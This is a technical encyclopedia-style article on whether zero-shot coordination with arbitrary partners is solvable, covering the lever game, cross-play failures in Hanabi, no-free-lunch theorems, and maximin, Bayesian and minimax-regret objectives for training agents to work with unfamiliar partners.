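# Whether Zero-Shot Coordination with Arbitrary Partners Is Solvable in Principle

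## What coordinating with an arbitrary partner means

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that work well with partners they have never met, without first rehearsing or agreeing on who will do what. An agent may be a program, a robot or a person. The name comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error from a reward. But game theorists and philosophers studied how people coordinate without speaking to each other long before anyone trained a machine to do it.

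### Coordination games and conventions

In a coordination game, all players receive the same payoff, and they do well only if their choices fit together. For example, drivers in the United States keep to the right, but they would be just as safe if everyone kept to the left. Such a practice is a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only because both sides follow it. People need not have agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) cites David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who must pull in time to move at all and do so without promising each other anything. But a stranger cannot work out a convention from the situation, because nothing about a road favours the right-hand side.

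In game theory, a policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or with what probability, after each history it may observe. Because a policy can depend on earlier events, a learning algorithm with its details fixed is also a policy. A best response to a partner's policy is one that achieves the highest payoff against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. Coordination games tend to have several equilibria, and a player who knows them all may still not know which one the partner expects.

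*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a small game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, once. If both pull the same lever, they share its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. Each lever gives an equilibrium, since the best response is always to match the partner's lever. Nine of these equilibria are equally good, and players who could talk briefly would agree on one of them.

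### The general model

Most tasks last longer than one pull, and the agents see different things along the way. The standard model for such tasks is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define it as a tuple which, with one change of letter, reads

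⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, R, {Oᵢ}, Z, b₀, T⟩

- N is the set of agents and S the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, and Oᵢ the set of observations it can receive.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ when the agents jointly take the actions a.
- R(s, a) is the reward, the same for everyone.
- Z(o | s, a) is the probability that the agents receive the observations o in state s after the joint actions a.
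- b₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and T is the last time step.

At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action using its own policy, which depends only on what that agent has seen and done. The agents then receive a shared reward, and the environment moves to its next state. A joint policy π contains one policy for each agent, and its value is the expected total reward, J(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T]. The lever game is a Dec-POMDP with two agents, one state, ten actions per agent, nothing to observe, and a single step (T = 0).

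Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers use as a test bed, needs much more of the model. Players see their partner's hand but not their own, and each hint about a card's colour or rank takes one of a limited supply of tokens. They try to complete five coloured stacks of five cards, for at most 25 points. Hanabi has conventions too, because experienced players give hints extra meaning. For example, naming a colour may tell the partner to play a particular card.

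### Self-play and cross-play

The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which an agent's partners are copies of itself or agents trained together with it. Training then maximizes J(π). Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. It suits two-player zero-sum games because all optimal policies in them are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one a training run finds.

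Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that have to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Each self-play run settles on one side at random, and robots from the same run never collide. But when robots from two separate runs are paired, they crash half the time. Both runs still met their training objective, which only covered robots trained together.

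Cross-play is the test that brings such failures out: it pairs agents from separate training runs or separate designers. For two joint policies π and ρ in a two-player game the score is

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ]

so that each side's agent takes each role once. Researchers average this over many pairs and compare it with the average self-play score. In the lever game, if every run settles on one of the nine better levers with equal chance, self-play earns 1 and cross-play earns 1/9.

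The gap can be almost as wide in a serious game such as Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with the same strong self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

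Self-play does not always produce incompatible conventions. When the same team also trained the agents to predict whether a card was playable, cross-play rose to 17.65, although this extra task did not directly target the conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving agents from five separate self-play runs did about as well with each other as with their own copies. How incompatible the conventions become probably depends on how many equally good solutions the task has and on whether the training method favours one of them.

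Language models are not trained on the particular game, but they can fail in the same way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or she can let Bob see the animal by giving up 5 points to remove a wall. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both earn the full 10 points if the players share the same convention. In one recorded episode, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning as Alice stated that neither convention had an inherent basis, and the model then used the light for "cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, described "dog" as the natural reading. Alice could have secured 5 points by removing the wall.

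A cross-play score is informative only to the extent that the agents were developed separately. Researchers usually run one team's code with different random seeds, which separates the agents far less than having two companies build them would. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much this matters for other-play, a training method that discourages arbitrary choices between symmetric options. They built 22 variants of the code, dropped the 11 whose agents played badly even with their own training partners, and paired the rest on a benchmark called Yokai. Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different variants 4.85, a difference well within the noise. This suggests that code-level details matter little here, but one team wrote all the variants, for one method and one game, so the result doesn't show what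 happens when two teams understand the same idea differently.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Hu and colleagues framed zero-shot coordination as the question of which learning rule designers should choose when they work separately on agents that must later act together. The agents will face tasks nobody can foresee, as the cars of rival manufacturers do in traffic. The designers may agree on a learning rule, which is a general procedure that turns a description of any task into a policy, but not on the policies themselves. It is hard to say where a rule ends and a hidden convention begins. Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share high-level ideas but no random seeds, parameters or code, and they concede that this distinction is vague.

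In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed ad hoc teamwork as the challenge of building a single agent that can join unfamiliar teammates and be useful to them. To compare candidates, they proposed drawing a task and a team able to reach some minimum expected score on it, replacing a random member with each candidate, and recording the result. Over many rounds, the candidate with the higher total is the better teammate. The other team members need not have been designed to work with strangers. They may be old software that nobody can change any more, and they may not represent the fact that they are on a team.

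In the lever game, the right action depends on where the partner came from, even when the payoffs are the same. Suppose the partners come from self-play runs spread evenly over the nine better levers. An ad hoc agent should then pull any one of those nine, which earns 1/9 on average, because the 0.9 lever earns nothing with such partners. Suppose instead that the partner's designer was also preparing for strangers and had no shared names for the levers. The 0.9 lever is then the only one both sides can single out, and Treutlein and colleagues identify it as the optimal choice for zero-shot coordination.

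Hu and colleagues also distinguished ad hoc agents, which usually learn about their teammates during the interaction, from zero-shot agents, which have no time to update their policy. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because a fixed policy can still respond to what the partner has done. Treutlein and colleagues point out that good zero-shot policies often build a convention within the episode.

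Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" loosely. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, class it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) uses it more broadly, to cover coordination with humans and with partners trained by any method. Both definitions are defensible as classifications, but neither separates partners that were also designed to work with unfamiliar agents from partners that were not, and that difference determines which approach to use.

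### Which partner, and solvable in what sense

"Arbitrary partner" has at least four meanings in this literature, and arguments about what is possible often slide from one to another.

Taken literally, "arbitrary partner" covers any policy. In the lever game, that includes a partner who always pulls lever 3, one who pulls at random, and one who never pulls the lever you would expect. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) starts with a class this wide, in which the partner's strategy may be any function from the history of play to probabilities over actions. The partner need not be competent or want the team to succeed. Stone and colleagues are stricter, requiring every agent in their pool to belong to at least one team that reaches the minimum score.

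A designer may instead know the partner distribution, meaning the probability of meeting each possible partner, but not which partner the agent will face. The agent then needs a best response to the mixture. If 60 per cent of partners pull lever 3 and the rest are spread across the other levers, the best response is to pull lever 3, with an expected payoff of 0.6. In practical work, researchers often make this kind of assumption when they train an agent against an artificial population of good players and hope that real partners will resemble them.

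Some partners adapt, for example by fictitious play, a learning rule that chooses the best response to the frequencies of the other player's past actions. If a player in a repeated lever game pulls lever 3 for a hundred rounds and then switches to lever 5, such a partner will stay on lever 3 for about another hundred rounds before following. An impatient player would conclude that lever 5 does not work. An adaptive partner's rule is still a function of history, so it formally belongs to the class of all policies. It deserves separate treatment because the player's own actions partly cause the behaviour they observe, and a short trial can be a very poor guide to what a choice would earn in the long run.

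In zero-shot coordination proper, the partner is a capable agent that is also trying to coordinate with strangers. This class is far smaller than the class of all possible partners, which should make coordination easier. But each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so neither can treat the other's behavior as fixed.

"Solvable" is also unclear. It can mean that an agent plays as well as possible the first time it meets a partner, when every mistake counts against it. In the one-shot lever game, each player pulls a lever only once, so they can't use anything they learn from the pull.

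Coordinating with an arbitrary partner can also mean playing as well as possible after learning. Loftin and Oliehoek use a standard of this sort, comparing the agent's long-run average payoff per round in an infinitely repeated game with what the best of a set of alternative strategies would have averaged against the same partner. The payoffs lost in a thousand bad rounds at the start don't affect this average. A partner who always pulls lever 3 is therefore easy to coordinate with, since a player who sees the first pull can match it from the second round on. But an early mistake can lower the average permanently with other partners, such as one who retreats for good to a safe option after a single disappointment.

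Lastly, a problem may have a solution that nobody can compute. A policy has to specify what to do after every possible history, and an agent with ten actions and ten possible observations faces 100 distinct histories after one step and ten billion after five. Treutlein and colleagues mention an example from game theory, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general method for selecting one equilibrium of a game, which is infeasible to compute for large games.

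Whether coordination with arbitrary partners is solvable in principle depends on which of these partners and which of these standards are meant. A proof about one combination may not settle another. For example, an agent can be optimal for a known partner distribution and useless with a partner from outside it. Similarly, a long-run guarantee does not cover the first round. Setting computation aside, the most demanding standard for play is the literal one, which requires the agent to do as well as possible at first meeting, whatever policy the partner follows.

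## Why no strategy is best across all possible partners

Even in the lever game, no policy is a best response to every partner, because a player who pulls lever 3 does well with some partners and badly with others. This doesn't rule out a policy that does better than the rest on average over all partners. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) shows that no search algorithm does better than the rest on average over all problems. Much of the reasoning carries over to partners, although the conditions are different.

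### The theorem for search algorithms

Wolpert and Macready consider a function f that gives each of a finite number of options a value. A search algorithm learns an option's value only by trying it. It picks options one at a time, may use the values it has already seen, and never tries the same option twice. Let v be the sequence of values it sees in its first m tries. Then for any two algorithms a and b,

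Σ_f P(v | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, b)

where the sum covers every possible function. If all functions are equally likely, any score that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that climbs towards high values finds them no faster, on average, than one that heads for low values or one that picks at random.

For example, with three options, each worth 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Suppose an algorithm tries one option and finds a 1. Four functions remain, and each untried option is worth 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so the observed value gives no information about the others.

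### One round with identical options

Now suppose there are n levers, and both players score 1 if they pull the same one and 0 otherwise. A partner may randomize, pulling lever j with probability qⱼ. A distribution over partners is relabelling-invariant if shuffling the names of the levers leaves it unchanged. Under such a distribution, for example, a partner who pulls lever 3 nine times in ten is as likely as one who pulls lever 7 that often.

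With such a distribution, every policy earns 1/n:

- Let pⱼ = E[qⱼ], the probability that a partner drawn from the distribution pulls lever j.
- Invariance makes pⱼ the same for every lever. These probabilities add up to 1, so each is 1/n.
- A player who pulls lever j with probability xⱼ, independently of the partner, earns Σⱼ xⱼpⱼ = (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ = 1/n.

Each partner can be perfectly predictable. A self-play run may produce an agent that always chooses the same lever, but if the runs settle evenly across the levers, no lever is more common than another in the population. The proof requires only the equal averages, which a distribution can have without being fully invariant.

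The options must be identical for every choice to do equally well against a partner who chooses uniformly at random. In Hu and colleagues' version, nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, so against such a partner the expected payoff is 0.1 for pulling any of the nine and 0.09 for pulling the tenth.

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, found the exact condition for the search theorem, which is also a symmetry. All algorithms perform equally if and only if any two functions that differ by a shuffling of the options are equally likely. One of their examples contains the four functions that each assign 1 to one of four points and 0 to the rest. These are also the payoffs in a four-lever game when the partner always pulls the same lever, with one function for each lever the partner might have chosen.

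### Repeated play against every possible strategy

Repeating the game lets a player learn from earlier rounds, but that may not be enough to coordinate with an arbitrary partner. Suppose both players see both pulls after each round, and the partner is equally likely to follow any deterministic strategy that depends on the history of play.

A deterministic strategy is a table with one entry for each possible history. With ten levers, a round has 100 possible outcomes, so a table for three rounds has 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 entries. There are 10 to the power of 10,101 such tables. Choosing a table uniformly at random is the same as filling in each entry independently with a random lever.

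At the start of any round, the player has seen only the entries for shorter histories. The partner's next move comes from an entry the player has not seen, so it is uniform over the n levers regardless of what has happened so far. The player therefore matches it with probability 1/n, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

With two levers and two rounds, each strategy has 1 + 4 = 5 entries, so there are 2^5 = 32 strategies. Suppose both players pull left in the first round. Sixteen strategies start with left, and after this history eight of them pull left again and eight pull right. The split is also even after every other first round.

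All policies have the same risk as well as the same average. Each round has a 1/n chance of a match, whatever happened before, so the number of matches has the same binomial distribution under every policy. Over 100 rounds with ten levers, every policy averages 10 matches, with a standard deviation of 3.

### What makes learning possible

The result no longer holds when a partner's past moves help predict its future ones. For example, a partner might always pull the same lever, with each of the ten equally likely. A player who watches the first round and then copies the partner's move expects 99.1 matches in 100 rounds, while one who ignores the partner still expects 10. This distribution is relabelling-invariant, so the chance of matching in the first round is still only 1/10. But all the entries in the partner's table are now equal, so seeing one reveals the rest.

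If the player sees only its own payoff, it has to search for the lever. Igel and Toussaint show that any search that avoids repeats takes an average of (n + 1)/2 tries to find one good option among n. With ten levers that is 5.5 tries, so over 100 rounds the player fails to match in 4.5 on average and matches in the other 95.5. The search theorem leaves out this kind of gain because it covers only algorithms that never return to an option, whereas most of the payoff in a repeated coordination game comes from repeating a success.

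The player also has to know what kind of structure to expect. Suppose the partner instead starts on a random lever and moves one lever along each round, going back to lever 1 after lever 10. After the first round, a player who copies the partner's last pull will never match the partner, while a player who pulls the next lever along will always match. Averaged over all partner strategies, the two players earn the same. Wolpert and Macready argue that, in optimization, the existence of structure does not justify an algorithm unless the designer knows the structure and builds it in.

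### Requiring partners to be competent

Stone and colleagues require every agent to belong to at least one team that reaches a minimum score. In the lever game, this requirement excludes very few of the partners who play from a random table, even though it seems to address the objection that nobody needs to coordinate with them.

In a single round, a partner who always pulls the same lever, whichever it is, gets a perfect score with a copy of itself. Requiring partners to score well with their own copies therefore removes only those who randomize too much. The requirement treats all levers alike, so if relabelling the levers left the distribution of partners unchanged before the removal, it still does afterwards, and every policy still earns 1/n on average, where n is the number of levers.

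In repeated play, the requirement rules out none of the 10 to the power of 10,101 deterministic strategies, because each has a perfect teammate that pulls the matching lever after every history. A stricter test, that a partner coordinate with a copy of itself, also rules out none of them. Two copies pull the same lever in the first round, so they see the same history and pull the same lever in every later round.

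In lever games, unusually many strategies score well with their own copies, because both players see the same things and have the same role. In Hanabi, the players hold different information, and a strategy chosen at random would almost certainly score badly even with its own copy. A competence test would exclude most Hanabi strategies, but it would not ensure that the rest play well together. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents would pass easily, because they played well with their training partners, yet they did badly with one another.

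One could instead require partners to do well with many different teammates, which would exclude the partner who always pulls lever 7. But the remaining partners would have to respond to what their teammates do, and partners who deliberately adapt raise other difficulties.

### Whether real partners are like this

One can also reasonably deny that real partners are spread uniformly over all strategies, because most of the tables follow no pattern, while people and trained agents usually do. Igel and Toussaint make a similar point about optimization: a randomly chosen distribution over functions has zero probability of meeting their condition. Even a modest restriction, such as a limit on how sharply values change between neighbouring options, violates it. But they call this only a possible "Free Appetizer", since some algorithm may now be better than others, but no one has shown which.

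Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform distribution as a tool for analysis, not a description of the world. He argues that showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed gives no reason to prefer any particular algorithm. In a version of the theorem that covers non-uniform distributions, an algorithm that beats another on some distributions of problems does correspondingly worse on the rest. A designer who replaces "all partners" with "realistic partners" therefore still has to specify how realistic partners behave.

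Experiments with learning agents support the objection. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms in a Diverse Set of Ad Hoc Team Problems*, tested five algorithms in teams whose members all kept adapting. In two-player games where both players had the same favourite outcome, worth 4 points, the algorithms' average payoffs late in play ranged from 3.91 to 3.99. They found "no clear winner" overall, but this isn't evidence for a no-free-lunch result, because the algorithms scored about equally in these games by all learning to coordinate. Each game also had only one best outcome, so the players did not have to choose between equally good conventions.

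The objection therefore holds against the repeated-play result as a prediction about real partners. It is much weaker against the one-round result, which assumes only that the population has no favourite option on average. Separate training runs that break ties at random will produce such a population. Drivers in the United States do have a favourite option, because nearly all of them keep right, but a newcomer can use this fact only if they know it.

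### A partial exception

Some algorithms for preparing to face an opponent do better than others, even averaged over all possible problems. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) studies a form of self-play in which players train one of them, the champion, for a later match. During training, the players sample the payoffs of various moves and replies. The champion then commits to one move, and its score is the payoff when the opponent's reply is the worst possible for the champion.

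The simplest example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of either ½ or 1, which gives 16 possible payoff tables. Suppose training has shown that one reply to move 1 gives ½ and one reply to move 2 gives 1. The worst case for move 1 is therefore ½. The worst case for move 2 depends on the untried reply, so it is ½ or 1 with equal probability, an average of ¾. Move 2 is therefore better on average over the tables that fit the evidence.

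This is possible because the score depends on replies that the players may not have sampled, while the 1997 theorem covers only scores computed from the values seen. This dependence also makes some ways of training better than others. Wolpert and Macready compared trying every reply to a single move with trying one reply to each of many moves. With the same number of trials, the first method gave a better worst case on average. As the number of moves and replies grows, the first method's advantage over choosing without training approaches 37 per cent, while the second's almost vanishes.

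The exception doesn't help in the lever game, where the payoffs are already known and every lever has the same worst case of 0 because the partner may pull a different one. Choosing among all n levers with equal probability guarantees an expected payoff of 1/n against any partner, but this is an advantage only for a player who has chosen to plan for the worst case. The exception also applies only when a champion is being prepared for a final match. Wolpert and Macready found that the original theorem still holds in the usual biological case, where species evolve together and there is no champion.

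### Why combining predictions is a different problem

A more recent theorem with a similar name, from Peng, Garg and Kleinberg's *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), concerns people and AI systems that make predictions together. Several agents each estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and a fixed rule turns their estimates into one answer. The agents are calibrated, which means, for example, that when an agent gives a probability of 0.9, the answer is yes in nine cases out of ten. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every setting. They prove that any reliable rule must always follow one particular agent, except in ties and in cases where some agent is completely certain.

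Averaging the estimates, for instance, is unreliable, as a small case that follows the construction in their proof shows. The correct answer is no in 3 of 32 cases and yes in the other 29. Ann cannot tell the 3 no cases from 27 of the yes cases, so she gives all 30 a 0.9 probability of yes. She recognizes the other 2 yes cases with certainty. Bob recognizes the 27 with certainty but cannot tell the 3 no cases from the other 2 yes cases, so he gives these five a 0.4 probability of yes. On the no cases, their average is 0.65, which wrongly rounds to yes. Averaging therefore makes 3 mistakes, as does Ann, while Bob makes 2. If we add 32 more cases in which Ann and Bob swap roles, averaging makes 6 mistakes in 64 cases, while Ann and Bob each make only 5 alone.

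Ann and Bob lack joint information, meaning they don't know how their two estimates, taken together, relate to the right answer. They know from calibration how often each is right, but not who is right when they disagree. A record of past cases would show that whenever one estimate is 0.9 and the other is 0.4, the answer is no. A rule based on that record would get all 64 cases right. Peng and colleagues identify learning from joint data and independence between the agents' predictions as ways to make collaboration work.

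Joint information of this kind does not solve the lever game. The 1/n result already assumes that the player knows the whole partner distribution and the payoff for every pair of pulls, yet the player can do no better than chance. The right lever is whichever one the partner pulls, and a population with no favourite gives the player no reason to expect one lever over another. Peng and colleagues' problem is different because each case has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the agents choose.

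## Worst-case, Bayesian and regret objectives for an unknown partner

Since no policy is a best response to every partner, a designer needs some other way to choose one. Decision theory has three standard objectives, each defined over a set C of partners the agent might meet. Let J(π, ρ) be the expected payoff when the agent follows policy π and the partner follows ρ, and let J*(ρ) be the highest expected payoff any policy could achieve with ρ.

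The maximin objective is to make the lowest payoff as high as possible:

max_π min_{ρ∈C} J(π, ρ)

A maximin designer plans for the partner with whom the agent does worst, and needs no view on how likely that partner is. The Bayesian objective does need one, in the form of a prior β that gives each partner a probability:

max_π Σ_{ρ∈C} β(ρ) J(π, ρ)

According to Mirsky and colleagues, ad hoc agents commonly start by assigning equal probability to each type in a list of hypothetical teammate types, then update these probabilities as they watch the teammate act.

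Regret is the gap between what the agent earned with a partner and what a best response would have earned. The minimax-regret objective is to keep the largest such gap small:

min_π max_{ρ∈C} [ J*(ρ) − J(π, ρ) ]

Regret is a separate objective only when the designer has no prior. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi et al., 2025) points out that J*(ρ) does not depend on the agent's policy, so with a known prior, the policy that minimizes expected regret also maximizes expected payoff.

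### The three objectives in the lever game

Suppose there are ten possible partners and ten levers, and partner i always pulls lever i. Levers 1 to 9 each give a reward of 1, and lever 10 gives 0.9. The player pulls each of the first nine levers with probability x and lever 10 with probability y, so 9x + y = 1.

For maximin, the player earns x with each of the first nine partners and 0.9y with the tenth. Raising one payoff lowers the other, so the minimum is highest when they are equal:

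- x = 0.9y, so 8.1y + y = 1
- y = 10/91 ≈ 0.110 and x = 9/91 ≈ 0.099

The player is therefore sure of an expected payoff of about 0.099 with any of the ten.

A best response earns 1 with each of the first nine partners and 0.9 with the tenth, so the regrets are 1 − x and 0.9(1 − y). The larger regret is lowest when they are equal:

- 1 − x = 0.9 − 0.9y, so x = 0.1 + 0.9y
- 0.9 + 8.1y + y = 1, so y = 1/91 ≈ 0.011 and x = 10/91 ≈ 0.110
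- the regret is 1 − 10/91 ≈ 0.890

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian player can pull any of the first nine levers, each worth 0.1, or mix them in any way.

| Policy | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Average over the ten partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.0989 | 0.9011 | 0.0989 |
| Minimax regret | 0.0099 | 0.8901 | 0.0999 |
| Always pull lever 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mix levers 1 to 9 evenly | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

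The maximin player pulls lever 10 more often than any other lever, to make up for its lower payoff. The minimax-regret player hardly ever pulls it, because failing to match a partner who pulls lever 10 gives a regret of only 0.9. All four policies still average about 0.1.

### When the prior is wrong

Now suppose the partner pulls lever 10 with probability e and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. Lever 10 is then worth 0.9e to the player, and each of the others is worth (1 − e)/9. Lever 10 is the better choice when

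0.9e > (1 − e)/9, so 8.1e > 1 − e, so e > 10/91 ≈ 0.110

The uniform prior has e = 0.1, so adding about one percentage point reverses the Bayesian choice. An error this small is harmless, because near the threshold every lever is worth about 0.099. Larger errors can greatly reduce the payoff. If half of all partners choose lever 10, pulling it earns 0.45 and pulling any other lever earns 0.056. The opposite mistake, pulling lever 10 when no partner ever does, loses less because the player earns 0 instead of 0.111. A prior that gives the real partner zero probability is even worse, because watching the partner can't correct it.

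### When the set contains a saboteur

Suppose there is also an eleventh partner who never pulls a lever. Every policy earns 0 with this partner, so every policy has the same lowest payoff, and the maximin objective no longer favours any of them. Regret is unaffected, because the best response to this partner also earns 0.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) deals with this by assuming that no partner can make all of the agent's policies earn the same. That excludes the partner who never pulls, but not one who pulls lever 7 once in a thousand rounds and otherwise does nothing. With that partner in the set, the maximin player pulls lever 7 about 99 per cent of the time to guarantee an expected payoff of about 0.001. It gives up nearly everything it could have earned with the nine partners who pull other levers. The regret with the near-absent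 partner is at most 0.001, so a minimax-regret player would ignore that partner. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), which considers games between teams, treats the worst case as a zero-sum game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the other side's type, and similarly warns that the resulting strategies can be too pessimistic.

Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on the benchmark. In the lever game, the benchmark is a player who already knows which lever the partner will pull. No real player can match that, so even the best policy has a regret of 0.890. If the benchmark is instead the best uninformed player under the uniform prior, who averages 0.1, always pulling lever 3 has no regret on average.

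Researchers measure regret against different benchmarks. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent's payoff with what the partner earns when playing with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues instead use the payoff from the best response to the partner. In one of their examples, two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. A partner who always fetches the first object always fails with its own copy, so the agent's regret on the self-play benchmark can never be above zero, however badly they do together. The best response is to fetch the second object, which always succeeds, so an agent who also fetches the first has the largest possible regret on the best-response benchmark.

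### Finding a worst-case prior

In the minimax-Bayes approach, the designer looks for the prior under which the agent would do worst and a policy that does as well as possible against it. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues developed this approach in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) for an agent that does not know its environment. They found that the worst-case prior varied between settings, but that the resulting policies were more robust than those trained on a uniform prior. Villin and colleagues applied the idea to unknown partners.

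In the lever game, the worst-case prior gives each of the first nine partners a probability of 9/91 and the tenth 10/91. This is the threshold from the previous calculation, at which every lever has an expected payoff of 9/91. Knowing this prior isn't enough to find the maximin policy, because always pulling lever 3 is also a best response to it but earns nothing with nine of the ten partners. The same prior is also the worst case for regret, although the minimax-regret policy is different. The designer therefore has to solve for the policy and the prior together.

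With a finite set of partners, such a solution exists. A randomized policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic ones, so the expected payoff is linear in the lottery's probabilities and also in the prior's, and the minimax theorem for zero-sum games applies:

max_π min_β J(π, β) = min_β max_π J(π, β)

where J(π, β) is the expected payoff under prior β. The agent then earns at least this value whatever the true distribution over the set. Villin and colleagues also want the agent to play well with its own copies, and there the argument has a gap. Two copies that randomize separately can fail to match each other, so their payoff is not linear in the lottery.

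The algorithm is a form of gradient descent-ascent:

1. Start with a uniform prior over scenarios, which are the possible line-ups of training partners and copies of the agent.
2. Estimate the agent's payoff in every scenario.
3. Move probability towards scenarios with low payoffs or, in the regret version, towards those with high regret.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more under the new prior, and repeat from step 2.

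The regret version costs more, because it needs an estimate of the best response in each scenario.

### What the minimax-Bayes experiments found

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game is not one of pure coordination, because a player gains by defecting while the other cooperates. Each player scores 4 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. The nine training partners included policies that always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player's last move, or act at random.

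The maximin policy had the highest guaranteed total, 3.00, against 2.26 for minimax regret and 2.00 for training on a uniform prior. It mostly defected, which is the only way to guarantee 1 point per round. Paired with a copy of itself, it therefore earned 3 points, while steady cooperation would have earned 12, so its regret was 9. Its training had concentrated so heavily on the defector that it had not learned how to play with a cooperative partner. The largest regret was 3.79 for the minimax-regret policy and 4.97 for the uniform-prior policy.

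The second test was Collaborative Cooking, in which two players with a limited view of a kitchen make and deliver tomato soup for 20 points per delivery. Villin and colleagues trained ten background partners with different attitudes to risk and to their teammates' rewards. They trained another ten in the same way from a different random seed and kept these for testing. The scores below combine two kitchen layouts and three runs.

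| How the agent was trained | Average, training set | Lowest, training set | Average, new partners | Lowest, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Uniform prior | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Both minimax methods did better than a uniform prior and did so again with the partners from Melting Pot, a public test suite. With those partners, the lowest score was 224.9 for maximin, 148.7 for minimax regret and 106.3 for the uniform prior.

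These results are good evidence for the training method but weaker evidence for the objectives. By definition, the optimal policy for a uniform prior has the highest average on the training set. The agent trained on that prior came third, so it can't have found that policy. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the prior during training works like a curriculum and speeds up learning. They also suspect that poor estimates of the best responses hurt the regret version's performance.

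The maximin agent's lowest score also fell from 225.3 to 66.0 when it played with new partners that differed from the training partners only in their random seed. The maximin guarantee covers only the training partners, though some of the drop may be because the new partners were harder to score with.

### Generating difficult partners

A designer can train an adversary to generate partners that expose the agent's weaknesses, rather than fixing the partners in advance. If the adversary is rewarded only for lowering the team's payoff, it learns to generate partners that sabotage the team. Rewarding it for the agent's regret discourages partners with whom no agent could do well, but doesn't eliminate sabotage.

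In an example from Wang and colleagues, the partner chooses X or Y and the agent chooses A or B. With X, the team earns 5 whatever the agent does. With Y, it earns 1 if the agent chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its regret is 0 with X and 1 − p with Y. An adversary rewarded for the agent's regret will therefore choose Y, which also earns the team less.

Their remedy is to add λ times the payoff the partner could earn with its best response. X then scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − p + λ, so X wins whenever λ is above ¼. In general, a partner that maximizes this score satisfies

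J*(ρ) ≥ (λ R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

where R_max is the most any team can earn and R_min is the least the current agent can earn with any partner. With λ = 3, the partner's best possible payoff is at least three quarters of the way from R_min to R_max.

Even then, a partner can be excellent with its own best response and useless as soon as the agent does anything unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues therefore measure regret and competence from every situation that arises in training, as well as from the start of the game. They tested this in a five-round matching game with an extra action that loses the team a point and ends the game. Partners trained only on regret from the start of the game were almost certain to take that action in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while partners trained with the full ROTATE method almost never took it.

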